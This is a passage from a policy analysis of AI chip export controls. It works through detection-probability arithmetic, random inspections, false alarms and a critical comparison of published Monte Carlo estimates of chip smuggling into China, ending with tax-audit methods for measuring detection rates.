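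The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) splits a detection probability into the chance of looking in the right place while the evidence is there and the chance of recognising it. To use invented numbers again, if an analyst reviews a company's filings every three months and a pending takeover is visible for one month before closing, the analyst has a one in three chance of seeing it in time. If the analyst would recognise a hidden Chinese buyer 30 per cent of the time, the chance of discovery before completion is 10 per cent (⅓ × 0.3). Because the two chances are multiplied, more frequent reviews could help as much as better analysts.

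The time formula also works for repeated shipments, with t as the number of shipments. If, for illustration, customs officers have a 5 per cent chance of stopping each shipment, a company that attempts 20 has a 64 per cent chance of losing at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). The officers then have the company's records and may be able to trace its earlier deals, although those chips have already reached their buyers. This is why Epoch AI says that "detection is easier than interception" and assumes a higher detection rate for chips than for some other illicit trades. The argument is weaker if the smuggler uses a new company for each shipment, since one company's records may not lead to the others.

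### Random checks

An inspector who cannot examine every chip can examine a random sample. If a fraction f of the chips on a list are missing, each check finds a chip in place with probability 1 − f. For n checks:

chance of finding at least one missing chip = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose 100 of Douro's 2,000 chips, or 5 per cent, are missing. An inspector who checks 59 chips has a 95 per cent chance of discovering that at least one is missing (1 − 0.95⁵⁹). Checking 59 would also be enough for a stock of 200,000 chips with 5 per cent missing, because the probability depends on the fraction missing and hardly at all on the size of the stock. A very small site needs fewer checks, because each chip found in place noticeably raises the fraction missing among the rest. If 5 of 100 chips are missing, 45 checks give the same 95 per cent chance.

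*Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), applied the formula to all the controlled chips outside the United States, which it put at 1 million in 2023. BIS would need ln(0.1) ÷ ln(0.99), or about 229, checks to have a 90 per cent chance of noticing that 10,000 chips were missing. Repeating this every six months would take about 460 checks a year. If the stock grew to 10 million, 10,000 chips would be 0.1 per cent of it instead of 1 per cent, and BIS would need about 4,600 checks a year. The paper suggested return requests as the cheapest way to carry out the checks, and estimated that 5,000 inspections a year would cost only about $12 million.

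CNAS describes a clean result as 90 per cent confidence that smuggling on this scale has not happened, but the formula gives the chance of finding a missing chip if 10,000 are gone. How much a clean result should reassure an official also depends on how likely large-scale smuggling seemed beforehand. If the official had put the chance at 50 per cent, a clean result would lower it to about 9 per cent. If the official had put it at 90 per cent, it would still be about 47 per cent.

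The calculation needs a complete list of chips and their locations, which BIS did not have when CNAS wrote. The inspector, not the owner, must also choose the sample at random. CNAS assumes that all chips are equally at risk but suggests checking trusted cloud providers' chips less often, which would let inspectors concentrate on riskier buyers.

Finally, the formula assumes that an inspector always recognises a missing chip, but someone may have replaced it with a replica, as prosecutors allege happened in the Super Micro case. If inspectors had a 50 per cent chance of recognising each replica (an invented figure), independently of the others, 59 checks would detect a missing chip 78 per cent of the time instead of 95. But the replicas at one site are probably all of similar quality, so an inspector who accepts one may accept them all. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the inspector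 recognises every replica checked and a 50 per cent chance that they recognise none, the overall chance of detection falls to about 48 per cent, and further checks can barely improve it.

### Combining signals

Checks of different kinds can also miss the same companies. Suppose, for illustration, that a KYC questionnaire, a comparison with the buyer's power supply and a review of shipping documents would each catch half of all front companies. If the checks fail independently, a front company passes all three with probability 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent, so together they catch 87.5 per cent. If the same half of the companies passes every check, all three together catch 50 per cent, the same as one check alone.

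The true detection probability could lie between these results, because some evaders are better at deception than others. Suppose half of the front companies are careless and have an 80 per cent chance of failing each check, while the other half are skilled and have a 20 per cent chance. Each check still catches half of all the companies. Together, the three checks catch 99 per cent of the careless companies but only 49 per cent of the skilled ones, for an average of 74 per cent. Nearly all the companies that escape are skilled, and these may well be the ones moving the most chips.

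A combination of checks could also do better than 87.5 per cent. If two checks each caught exactly the companies the other missed, together they would catch all of them. Enforcers choosing an additional check should therefore care less about its success rate alone than about whether it catches companies the existing checks miss.

Baker and colleagues apply this idea to agreements between states on AI. They propose six layers of verification, including security features inside chips, separate devices that monitor the chips, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence. An operator that defeats a chip's security features could still be reported by an employee. But Baker and colleagues call the layers only "largely independent", and many of the technologies do not exist yet, so nobody has measured how often the layers would fail together. Koopmanschap and Barten also say that public information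 is a poor guide to what intelligence agencies can find by combining all their methods.

The order of the checks also affects the probability of detection. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using location checks first and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. Suppose the location check flags half of all diversions and an inspection confirms 80 per cent of the diversions it examines (both figures are invented). If inspectors visit only flagged sites, they find 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 per cent, of diversions. If they visited every site and officials also acted on location alarms alone, the two independent checks would find 90 per cent. Inspecting only flagged sites saves a great deal of money and protects honest operators, but inspectors cannot find diversions that the location check missed.

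### The least-watched route

Adding checks on smuggling does not help to detect a rental. Baker and colleagues point out that an evader who wants to minimise the risk of discovery will choose the route where that risk is lowest, so the chance of detection for the whole system is roughly the chance on that route.

Suppose the authorities discover 60 per cent of smuggling operations, 30 per cent of hidden takeovers and 20 per cent of hidden rentals. A company that could use any of the three would rent, so its risk of discovery would be 20 per cent, not the 37 per cent average of the three. If better customs work raised the figure for smuggling to 90 per cent, the company's risk would still be 20 per cent. These percentages are invented, but the problem was real before November 2026. Most lawyers then considered renting lawful, so a company that could make do with rented chips had little reason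 to risk smuggling them.

Baker and colleagues add two caveats. The first is that cost and other practical considerations may lead the evader to accept a greater risk of detection. A takeover can cost far more than a rental, and a military that needs chips on its own premises cannot rent them abroad, so it may smuggle them in despite the 60 per cent risk. The second is that the evader has to know roughly how well the authorities watch each route, which is easier for a large company with good lawyers than for a small broker.

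The other caveat concerns evaders who commit small violations on several routes. If a company obtained a third of its chips by each route, and each route's risk stayed the same and was independent of the others, the authorities would have a 78 per cent chance of discovering at least one part (1 − 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8), so splitting the chips would be a mistake. But smaller amounts may attract less attention. If each part carried a risk of only 5 per cent, the total risk would be 14 per cent, lower than for renting everything. Whether splitting helps the evader therefore depends on how quickly the risk falls with size, which is seldom public.

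### Does adding layers help the evader?

In *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, a 2024 study for the think tank CSIS, Harithas argues that smuggling is probably more common than people suspect, partly because of the "compounding risk profile" when smugglers combine several tactics. Harithas goes further in the introduction, describing the risk of evasion as rising almost exponentially with the length and complexity of the operation.

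If each step has a fixed and independent risk of discovery, adding steps instead makes discovery more likely. With an invented risk of 10 per cent a step, an operation with five steps has a 41 per cent chance of discovery (1 − 0.9⁵) and one with ten has a 65 per cent chance. Harithas concedes that a single weak point, such as a poorly forged document, can compromise the whole operation, which is why extra steps add risk in this calculation.

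For the claim to hold, each layer has to make the others safer. Suppose a direct sale to a restricted company has a 40 per cent chance of discovery. Adding three intermediaries, each with a 5 per cent risk of its own, reduces the risk in the original sale to 10 per cent. The total is then:

1 − 0.9 × 0.95³ = 23 per cent

The intermediaries have helped. If they had reduced the original risk only to 35 per cent, the total would have been 44 per cent, and the company would have been safer without them. The break-even point with these invented figures is 30 per cent. Harithas rates how likely each tactic is to escape detection as low, medium or high, but does not measure how much one tactic reduces the risk of another, so the study does not establish that combining layers lowers the smuggler's overall risk.

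The claim is more plausible for companies than for shipments. A chain of intermediaries gives customs officers more chances to stop the chips, but may make it harder to prove who ordered them. The restricted company could therefore lose more shipments and still be less likely to face charges.

The LessWrong essay *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that a defender can keep adding checks until cheating is no longer worthwhile, because a cheat who needs to stay hidden fails after a single discovery. It borrows a condition from cryptography, that deterrence works when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. In a hypothetical case where an evader expects to gain $20 million and would lose $50 million if caught, the chance of detection has to be above 40 per cent.

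In practice, one discovery is often not enough, as with the holds on Company-1's orders. A step puts the evader at risk only if the person who notices something acts on it and does not accept a false explanation.

### False alarms

Any check that catches evaders will also flag some honest buyers. As an invented example, suppose 20 of a seller's 1,000 buyers are evaders, and a screening test catches 80 per cent of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other buyers.

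| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaders | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Honest buyers | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The test has a detection probability of 80 per cent, but only 16 of the 65 buyers it flags, or 25 per cent, are evaders. Honest buyers outnumber evaders by so much that even a small error rate produces more false alarms than correct ones.

The proportion of evaders among the buyers, known as the base rate, therefore matters as much as the quality of the test. If 200 of the 1,000 buyers were evaders, the same test would produce 160 true alarms and 40 false ones, so 80 per cent of its alarms would be right. This is a good reason to test new companies placing very large orders before testing everyone. But the base rate for chip buyers is unknown, so a seller cannot use the test's error rates alone to work out how much to trust an alarm.

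A second, independent test can remove most of the false alarms. If it has the same error rates and the seller applies it only to the 65 flagged buyers, it will flag about 13 evaders and two or three honest buyers, so about 84 per cent of the buyers still flagged will be evaders. But the two tests together catch only 64 per cent of all evaders (0.8 × 0.8).

The export rules distinguish between suspicion and knowledge in a similar way. A buyer flagged once has a 25 per cent chance of being an evader, which is enough for a red flag and an inquiry but hardly amounts to "awareness of a high probability". After a second alarm, a seller who shipped without a good explanation would find it much harder to deny such awareness.

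BIS can investigate only a limited number of alarms. According to CNAS, it made about 1,000 end-use checks in 2021, covering every kind of controlled product. Nine-tenths of them came after shipment, often too late to intercept the goods. With 20,000 buyers and the same invented rates, the screening test would produce 1,300 alarms, more than a year's checks, and 980 of them would be false. The IAEA generally sets a low false-alarm probability for its statistical tests, such as 1 per cent, to limit the number of discrepancies it has to investigate. But a stricter threshold usually means missing more real diversions.

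False alarms also accumulate when a monitor repeats its test many times. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a way to recognise AI training from a data centre's electricity meter when the operator has declared a different workload. The method tests each of the 288 five-minute windows in a day and wrongly flags about 1 per cent of them at an innocent site. If the errors were independent, an agency that treated every flag as a detection would have a 94 per cent chance of wrongly suspecting such a site at least once a day (1 − 0.99²⁸⁸).

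One solution in the paper is to count the alarms over a fixed period and flag the site only if there are too many to be a coincidence. An innocent site would average about three alarms a day, while a concealed training run that set off the test in a hypothetical 4 per cent of windows would average 11 or 12. After a day of monitoring, the counting rule wrongly flagged two of 2,000 innocent runs. The concealed runs that were hardest to detect still set off the test at several times the innocent rate, so a monitor could identify them by watching for longer.

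## How models estimate the share of smuggling that is detected

Indictments and news reports give a rough figure for the known cases of chip smuggling, but nobody has counted the total, so researchers have modelled it. The most detailed model, by Epoch AI, estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents of computing power were smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculated part of this total by assuming that the authorities or journalists discover about 25 per cent of smuggling. Dividing the known cases by the total therefore largely returns that assumption and does not measure the share detected.

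### Monte Carlo estimation

The main estimates all come from Monte Carlo simulation. The modeller splits the unknown total into inputs that are easier to guess, such as the number of sellers and the number of chips each one sells, and chooses a range of plausible values for each. A computer draws a random value from every range, multiplies them to get one possible total, and repeats the process. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, used 200,000 repetitions.

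If the ranges are 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller per year, one run might draw 60 sellers and 900 chips each, for a total of 54,000 chips a year. Another might draw 110 sellers and 3,000 chips each, for 330,000. The median is the middle total when all the totals are sorted by size, and the 90 per cent interval is the range left after dropping the lowest and highest 5 per cent.

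This interval expresses the modeller's uncertainty about the inputs, and running the simulation more times cannot correct a bad input. If 400 companies were selling smuggled chips, a simulation that almost never assumed more than 150 such companies would be badly off however many times it ran.

### The forecasts of 2023

The first estimates were conditional forecasts. In *AI chip smuggling into China*, a report for the think tank IAPS, Grunewald and Aird (2023) estimated how many chips smugglers could move in 2025 if people linked to China attempted it on a large scale and nobody introduced new countermeasures. Their central estimate was 5,500, with a 95 per cent interval of 150 to 200,000. They modelled two schemes. Shell companies placing many small orders with distributors might obtain 1,500 chips, and a few real cloud companies acting as fronts and buying in bulk might obtain 14,000.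 The final figure also reflected their sense that large-scale smuggling is harder than it looks. For 2023, they expected only hundreds of smuggled chips.

Later that month, in its working paper proposing random chip inspections, CNAS estimated that thousands to tens of thousands of chips could be smuggled each year. It cautioned that the result mainly showed that large-scale smuggling was plausible.

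The central forecasts now look much too low. Prosecutors allege that $510 million of Super Micro servers went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. At the average price implied by Epoch AI's figures for that case, those servers would have held about 16,000 chips, nearly three times what Grunewald and Aird expected from all smugglers in the whole year. The figure is still well inside their interval, but that is weak support for the forecast because the top of the interval is more than 1,000 times the bottom.

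### The CNAS estimate for 2024

By 2025 there was enough reporting on the Chinese market to attempt an estimate of how many AI chips had been smuggled there. A second CNAS paper, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), estimates a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024. Epoch AI gives the 90 per cent interval as 17,000 to 772,000.

Most of that comes from a simple product, the number of sellers in China multiplied by their sales. Reporters for the Wall Street Journal had found about 70 sellers openly advertising restricted chips, and Grunewald and Fist found a similar number in their own searches. They allowed for roughly half or double that, which gave a range of 38 to 150. For sales they used 17 to 1,000 chips per seller per month. The middle of each range, in the sense of being as many times above the bottom as below the top, is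 about 75 sellers and 130 chips:

75 sellers × 130 chips × 12 months = 117,000 chips

The model also includes between one and ten cloud companies acting as fronts, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and sending 40 to 99 per cent of them to China. Grunewald and Fist estimate a 75 per cent chance that small sellers are the only major route, a 20 per cent chance that both routes operate, and a 5 per cent chance that their whole framework is wrong.

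Sales per seller is the most doubtful input. Grunewald and Fist calculated from news reports that the average seller moved about 200 chips a year, but they used that average as the bottom of their range. At that average, 75 sellers would have moved about 15,000 chips, roughly a ninth of the published median. They had reason to go higher, since reporters had found single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and the biggest smugglers probably avoid reporters. But, as they acknowledge, the press is more likely to notice a large order than a small one. The estimate therefore depends heavily on a judgement about sellers whom nobody has interviewed.

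As a rough check, they counted advertisements on three Chinese websites and found 57 for servers and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for card listings:

57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400 chips

This seems to support a six-figure total, but it assumes that sellers who did not state their stock held average amounts, and some of the listings may have been fake. Grunewald and Fist call the data patchy and probably unreliable, and treat the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists.

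### ChinaTalk's extension to 2025

ChinaTalk ran a similar simulation for 2025 and got a median of 312,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval of 176,000 to 565,000. Adding the CNAS figure for 2024 produced a two-year total of 452,000, with a range of 193,500 to 1,345,000.

ChinaTalk's total mixes units. Grunewald and Fist estimated 140,000 chips, which ChinaTalk treated as 140,000 H100-equivalents because it reasoned that smugglers would mostly have bothered with H100s and H200s. But in their CNAS model, Grunewald and Fist assumed that about a third of the chips were A100s, each worth only about 0.32 of an H100. Epoch AI converts the CNAS estimate to 103,000 H100-equivalents, which would lower ChinaTalk's total to about 415,000. The range is also too wide for a 90 per cent interval, because ChinaTalk added the two lower ends together and the two upper ends together. That would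 be correct only if an unusually low result for one year always went with an equally low result for the other.

Before prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges in March 2026, the simulation's median estimate for 2025 was 240,000. After the charges, the author raised the lower bound on smuggling, and the median rose by 30 per cent. ChinaTalk presents this change as a sign of how fragile the estimate is.

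### Epoch AI's two arms

Epoch AI estimated total chip smuggling into China in two ways. A smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain outside China, and someone has to sell or deliver it inside China. One estimate starts from known diversions, and the other starts from the Chinese market.

To estimate diversion, Epoch AI listed 12 alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, ranging from one involving a student with six A100s to one involving Super Micro. The cases involve about 157,000 chips in total, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The second figure is higher because many of the chips are Blackwells, and a B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s. Epoch AI discounted the cases to allow for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, then divided the result by the assumed detection rate. This gave a median estimate of about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval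 of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI's resale estimate reuses the CNAS ranges for the number of sellers and their sales in 2024. For 2025, it widens the range to 20 to 200 sellers because fewer journalists had counted them. Epoch AI also raised the upper end of the sales range for April to July 2025, when the United States restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. The Financial Times had reported that one seller, Gate of the Era, handled almost $400 million of chips in that period.

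Epoch AI's model treats sales per seller differently from the CNAS model, which affects the width of the interval. If a model draws one sales figure and applies it to all the sellers, the total varies widely from run to run. If it draws a separate figure for each, the high and low draws cancel out and the total looks more certain than it is. Epoch AI drew a separate figure for each seller but added a shared shock that moves the whole market up or down. It then assumed that dealers of this kind handle about 82 per cent of smuggled chips, which raises the total by 22 per cent (1 ÷ 0.82). This part of the model produced an estimate of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

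To combine the arms, the computer averages a draw from each, giving more weight to diversion. The combined median, 660,000, is close to the higher of the two arms' medians because both distributions have a long tail of very large values. For example, if each arm were equally likely to give 400,000, 600,000 or 1.1 million, both medians would be 600,000, but the median of the nine possible averages would be 750,000.

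The table gives medians, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets except where it says otherwise.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Aird | 2025, if attempted on a large scale | 5,500 (95% interval 150–200,000) | Not given |
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000), as converted by Epoch AI |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000), as converted by Epoch AI | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
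| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

### Why the total is not 282,000 divided by 25 per cent

If every allegation were true and a quarter of smuggling had been detected, the total would be 282,000 ÷ 0.25, or about 1.13 million H100-equivalents. The diversion arm's median is less than half of that, mainly because Epoch AI applied discounts to the cases before dividing.

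Its notes explain the largest of them. The model treats between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of the Super Micro servers as having gone to China. For Megaspeed, whose 50,000 missing chips may not have been smuggled at all, the range is zero to 50,000. Epoch AI also assumed that about 80 per cent of what the sources allege is accurate. Taking the middle of each range gives a rough reconstruction:

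| Step | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| All allegations | 282,000 |
| Count $1.875 billion of Super Micro servers instead of $2.5 billion | 247,000 |
| Count 25,000 Megaspeed chips instead of 50,000 | 191,000 |
| Multiply by 80 per cent for accuracy | 153,000 |
| Divide by a 25 per cent detection rate | 612,000 |

That is within about 15 per cent of the published 530,000. The remaining gap probably comes from discounts on the smaller cases and from ranges whose typical value is below the midpoint. A median of 530,000 at a 25 per cent detection rate implies that Epoch AI in effect counted about 132,500 H100-equivalents as both detected and smuggled, a little under half of the amount alleged.

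The next table shows how much depends on the detection rate.

| Assumed detection rate | Total if every allegation is true | Total after the implied discounts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,820,000 | 1,325,000 |
| 25% | 1,128,000 | 530,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 221,000 |
| 80% | 353,000 | 166,000 |

With the discounts fixed, lowering the assumed detection rate from 60 to 10 per cent raises the estimated total from 221,000 to 1.3 million. The published interval for this arm, which includes every source of uncertainty, is only somewhat wider than that range. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the detection rate, which nobody has measured.

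Epoch AI's main text gives the 90 per cent range for the detection rate as 10 to 80 per cent, but a footnote gives it as 10 to 60. The model probably used the footnote's range. The footnote gives the median as 24.5 per cent, which is the geometric mean of 10 and 60, whereas the geometric mean of 10 and 80 is 28.3. An upper limit of 80 per cent would also have lowered the low end of the diversion arm to about 166,000 or less, and the published figure is 180,000. The discrepancy hardly affects the upper end of the estimate, which depends on the lower limit of 10 per cent.

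### A borrowed rate

Epoch AI took its detection rate from other kinds of crime. In a footnote, it cites rates of 25 per cent for tax evasion and 33 per cent for corporate fraud, and argues that chip smuggling is more like these crimes than like drug smuggling because it has an element of financial fraud. The comparison has some merit, because front companies file accounts, borrow money and sign contracts, much as fraudulent firms do.

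But a detection rate depends on who is looking and what powers they have. Many chip smugglers operate in countries where BIS has few staff and limited authority. Grunewald and Fist report that a single export control officer covered all of South-East Asia and Australasia. It is also unclear from the footnote whether the borrowed rates are shares of offenders or of money, while the model's rate is a share of compute. Epoch AI acknowledges this weakness, saying of rates of 10 and 80 per cent that "the available evidence does not allow us to choose between them with confidence".

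With a fixed detection rate, every new discovery also raises the estimate of total smuggling. Six months after Epoch AI published its report, federal agents arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer over servers that might have held 8,500 chips. If those were H100s, adding them to the list of cases with the same discount for accuracy would raise the estimated total by about 27,000 H100-equivalents (8,500 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25). But if the old total was right, it already included those chips among the undetected ones, so the discovery should raise the detection rate and leave the total unchanged. The total should rise only if the case suggests that smuggling was more common than Epoch AI had thought. If a model kept the rate at 25 per cent as cases accumulated, its estimate of smuggling would keep growing even when enforcers were only detecting a larger share of it.

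### Two cases dominate

Super Micro and Megaspeed account for 252,000 of the 282,000 alleged H100-equivalents, or 89 per cent. Epoch AI's range for Megaspeed is reasonable given the doubts about that case, but it leaves the estimate sensitive to a single company. In the reconstruction above, the total would be about 434,000 if none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China and 790,000 if all of them did.

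Relying on a few large cases also makes it risky to apply one detection rate to all smuggling. Large schemes may be easier to notice because they involve more people, shipments and money. Suppose investigators find 60 per cent of the compute in schemes the size of these two and only 10 per cent of the rest. The total estimated from the discounted cases would then be about 455,000 instead of 612,000. But large schemes may also have better lawyers and more convincing paperwork, which could make them harder to detect. If investigators found only 15 per cent of the compute in large schemes and 50 per cent of the rest, the estimated total would be about 908,000. These rates are invented, and nobody yet has evidence for preferring either pair.

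### Can the resale arm check the rate?

The resale estimate does not use a detection rate, so it could in principle be used to test the rate assumed in the other estimate. If the true total is the resale median of 700,000, the 132,500 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI in effect counted as detected are 19 per cent of it, reasonably close to the assumed 25. At the ends of the resale interval, the detected share would be about 6 per cent (132,500 ÷ 2.3 million) or 58 per cent (132,500 ÷ 230,000), a range no narrower than the one Epoch AI started with. The Chinese market data are therefore compatible with detection rates of 10, 25 or 50 per cent.

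Epoch AI says that the market evidence helps to tighten its intervals. The combined interval is narrower than either method's, with a lower end of 290,000 compared with 180,000 and 230,000. But averaging separate draws from any two wide distributions would narrow the interval, because the errors partly cancel. Averaging makes sense when two measurements have unrelated errors, but when the question is which of two doubtful methods to believe, it is more cautious to draw sometimes from one and sometimes from the other. This would put the median between 530,000 and 700,000, the lower end of the interval between 180,000 and 230,000, and the upper end between 1.6 and 2.3 million.

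The faults of the two arms are probably related, since both depend on what reporters happened to find. Five of the 12 diversion cases also appear in the resale evidence, but they involve only about 9,000 H100-equivalents, so using them in both arms is a small problem. The larger overlap may come from the Financial Times's report that over $1 billion of chips reached China during the H20 restrictions. Epoch AI acknowledges that some of those chips may have been in the servers described in the Super Micro indictment.

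### Agreement between the models

The three estimates for 2024 are similar, but they are not three independent pieces of evidence. Grunewald and Fist estimated 140,000 chips, and Epoch AI estimated 169,000. Half of Epoch AI's model uses the same count of sellers and the same range of sales as Grunewald and Fist's, and ChinaTalk took its figure directly from CNAS. If the Wall Street Journal's reporters had found 30 sellers instead of 70, all three estimates would probably have been lower. The researchers also know one another's work, which is normal among specialists and probably improved the models. Grunewald co-wrote both the IAPS forecast and the CNAS estimate, and he, Fist and ChinaTalk's analyst all commented on Epoch AI's report.

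ChinaTalk's estimate that China has access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents of compute has a better claim to independent support. A colleague estimated how much compute Chinese companies need to train and run their models and got nearly the same number, and the two compared results only afterwards. However, this agreement provides little evidence about smuggling, because smuggled chips make up only 16 per cent of the total. Without them, the total would still be 2.4 million, well within ChinaTalk's range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

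Customs records are a more useful check because they do not depend on an assumed detection rate or on interviews with dealers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a September 2026 analysis that found China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the average price in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 chips. Two countries' records of the same trade often disagree for innocent reasons, for instance because one records where goods were made and the other where they went next, and not every server contains AI chips. Even so, a gap of this size on one route makes totals in the low tens of thousands of smuggled chips hard to believe.

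Other estimates are much higher or much lower. The research firm SemiAnalysis put the restricted Nvidia hardware in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* from November 2026. Tom's Hardware converts this to about 2.1 million chips if they were all H200s or 1.5 million if they were all B200s, assuming the figure covers only the chips. If it also covers the rest of each server and the cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would run only about 920,000 H100s, based on the planning figures used earlier for Meridian's order. SemiAnalysis did not disclose the number or mix of chips, so it is unclear whether it disagrees with Epoch AI about the amount of smuggling or is measuring something else. Its figure may also include chips that arrived in 2026.

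Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket". In Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, a spokesperson put diversion at "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases". Court cases include only detected smuggling, so this figure does not estimate the total. Nvidia did not say what the percentage was a share of. If it meant the world's roughly 20 million advanced AI chips, half of one per cent would be 100,000. If 25 per cent of smuggled chips were detected, the total smuggled would be up to 400,000, not far below Epoch AI's median of 466,000.

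### What the models leave out

Epoch AI counts only chips that enter China. It excludes compute that Chinese customers rent abroad, which it describes as generally lawful under the rules in force in April 2026. ChinaTalk estimated that compute separately, at about 1,026,000 H100-equivalents with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million, which is more than twice its estimate for smuggling. The largest source of uncertainty was a cluster that ByteDance uses in Johor, Malaysia, and ChinaTalk's simulation included a multiplier for unreported rentals. ChinaTalk adds that delays over long distances probably prevent Chinese companies from using these chips for large-scale training. That seems wrong, because the chips that have to exchange data quickly are inside the same data centre, and Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly trained models in South-East Asia.

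Even proof that a Chinese developer used restricted chips may not show how it got them. Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models* describes a November 2026 analysis of published model weights from DeepSeek, Moonshot and others, which found signs of training on Blackwell chips. The chips could have been smuggled into China or located in a rented data centre abroad.

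The smuggling models also omit chips that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries bought and kept outside China. Under BIS's reading of the headquarters test, many of those purchases needed a licence. The only public figure for these chips is the unnamed source's guess of hundreds of thousands, so there could be about as many of them as smuggled chips. Some may be included in ChinaTalk's figure for remote access, which covers data centres that Chinese companies built abroad. No model counts takeovers of foreign firms that already held chips.

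The estimates also leave out orders placed with chip factories. Grunewald and Fist cite reports that TSMC made 2 to 3 million dies (the bare pieces of silicon inside a chip) for Huawei, a company on the Entity List. They calculate that these were enough for 750,000 to 1.125 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. At the conversion rate ChinaTalk uses, that is roughly 580,000 to 860,000 H100-equivalents, about as much as all the smuggling in Epoch AI's central estimate. If the orders broke the rules, they count as detected, because TSMC reported a possible violation to the US government in 2024.

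What a model counts can change the detected share more than any of its statistical refinements. With Epoch AI's combined median as the total, the share for smuggling is about 20 per cent (132,500 ÷ 660,000). Adding the lower Huawei figure to both the detected amount and the total would raise it to about 57 per cent. If instead 500,000 H100-equivalents of rented compute were violations under BIS's new reading of its 2023 controls, and nobody had detected any of them at the time, the share would fall to about 11 per cent.

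## Ways to measure a detection rate

No one can directly count undetected cases of evasion, so Epoch AI borrowed its detection rate from other kinds of crime. Researchers who study tax evasion and corporate fraud face the same problem and have found ways to estimate how much investigators miss. Some of these methods could also work for AI chips.

### Random audits of taxpayers

Chip-smuggling cases are usually discovered because somebody had a reason to look, so they provide little evidence about buyers whom nobody suspected. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, avoids this problem by auditing some taxpayers at random. For tax years 2006 to 2015, it selected about 14,000 individual returns a year this way. Because the selection did not depend on suspicion, the IRS could generalize the results to all taxpayers.

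An examiner can miss evasion on a dishonest return, and one remedy is to check the return again with better information. In a 1976 study, IRS examiners re-examined some audited returns using records that the first examiners did not normally have, and found considerable further evasion. *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection* (Feinstein, 1991) reports that the agency used this and other studies to calculate multipliers of 1.0 to 3.28 for different types of income and deduction.

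Feinstein used differences between examiners to infer what they miss, a method called detection-controlled estimation. Suppose three examiners each audit many similar returns and find, on average, $1,000, $600 and $400 of unreported income per return. Because the returns are similar, the differences must come mainly from the examiners. If the best examiner finds everything, the true average is $1,000 and the three together detect 67 per cent of the unreported income (2,000 ÷ 3,000). If the best examiner finds only 75 per cent, the true average is $1,333 and together they detect 50 per cent (2,000 ÷ 4,000).

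The comparison therefore ranks the examiners, but the overall rate depends on how good the best one is. Feinstein estimated this from audits of 1982 and 1985 returns, using one equation for how much people evade and another for the fraction an examiner finds. The average examiner detected about half of all evasion. The rate for the best examiners ranged from about 75 to over 90 per cent, depending on the version of the model, and Feinstein warned that the data could not easily distinguish a lot of evasion with poor detection from a little evasion with good detection. The model put unpaid tax for 1987 at $83.7 billion, close to the IRS's figure of $84.9 billion. Feinstein took this as support for both estimates, though about $18 billion of each came from the same IRS estimates for corporations and people who file no return.

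The IRS still uses the method. According to *Tax Gap*, a 2024 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), audits for 2014 to 2016 pointed to $145 billion a year of tax that individuals had under-reported. The adjustment for undetected evasion raised this to $278 billion, which implies a detection rate of 52 per cent. For the self-employed, it raised $34 billion to $80 billion, which implies a rate of about 43 per cent. IRS officials told GAO that the adjustment could be too low if every examiner misses the same thing, or too high if some examiners report evasion that is not there. The IRS cannot easily test the adjustment because it cannot audit the same taxpayer twice.

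There is good evidence that every examiner misses some things. In *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2025) studied taxpayers who had disclosed hidden offshore assets during a crackdown between 2009 and 2012. Random audits had rarely found this evasion while it was going on. The audits also missed a lot of evasion in private businesses whose profits are taxed as their owners' income, because examiners usually did not check whether the business had reported its income properly. When the IRS audited a small random sample of one type of such business, it found that about 20 per cent of their net income was unreported, roughly five times what the audits of individuals had detected.

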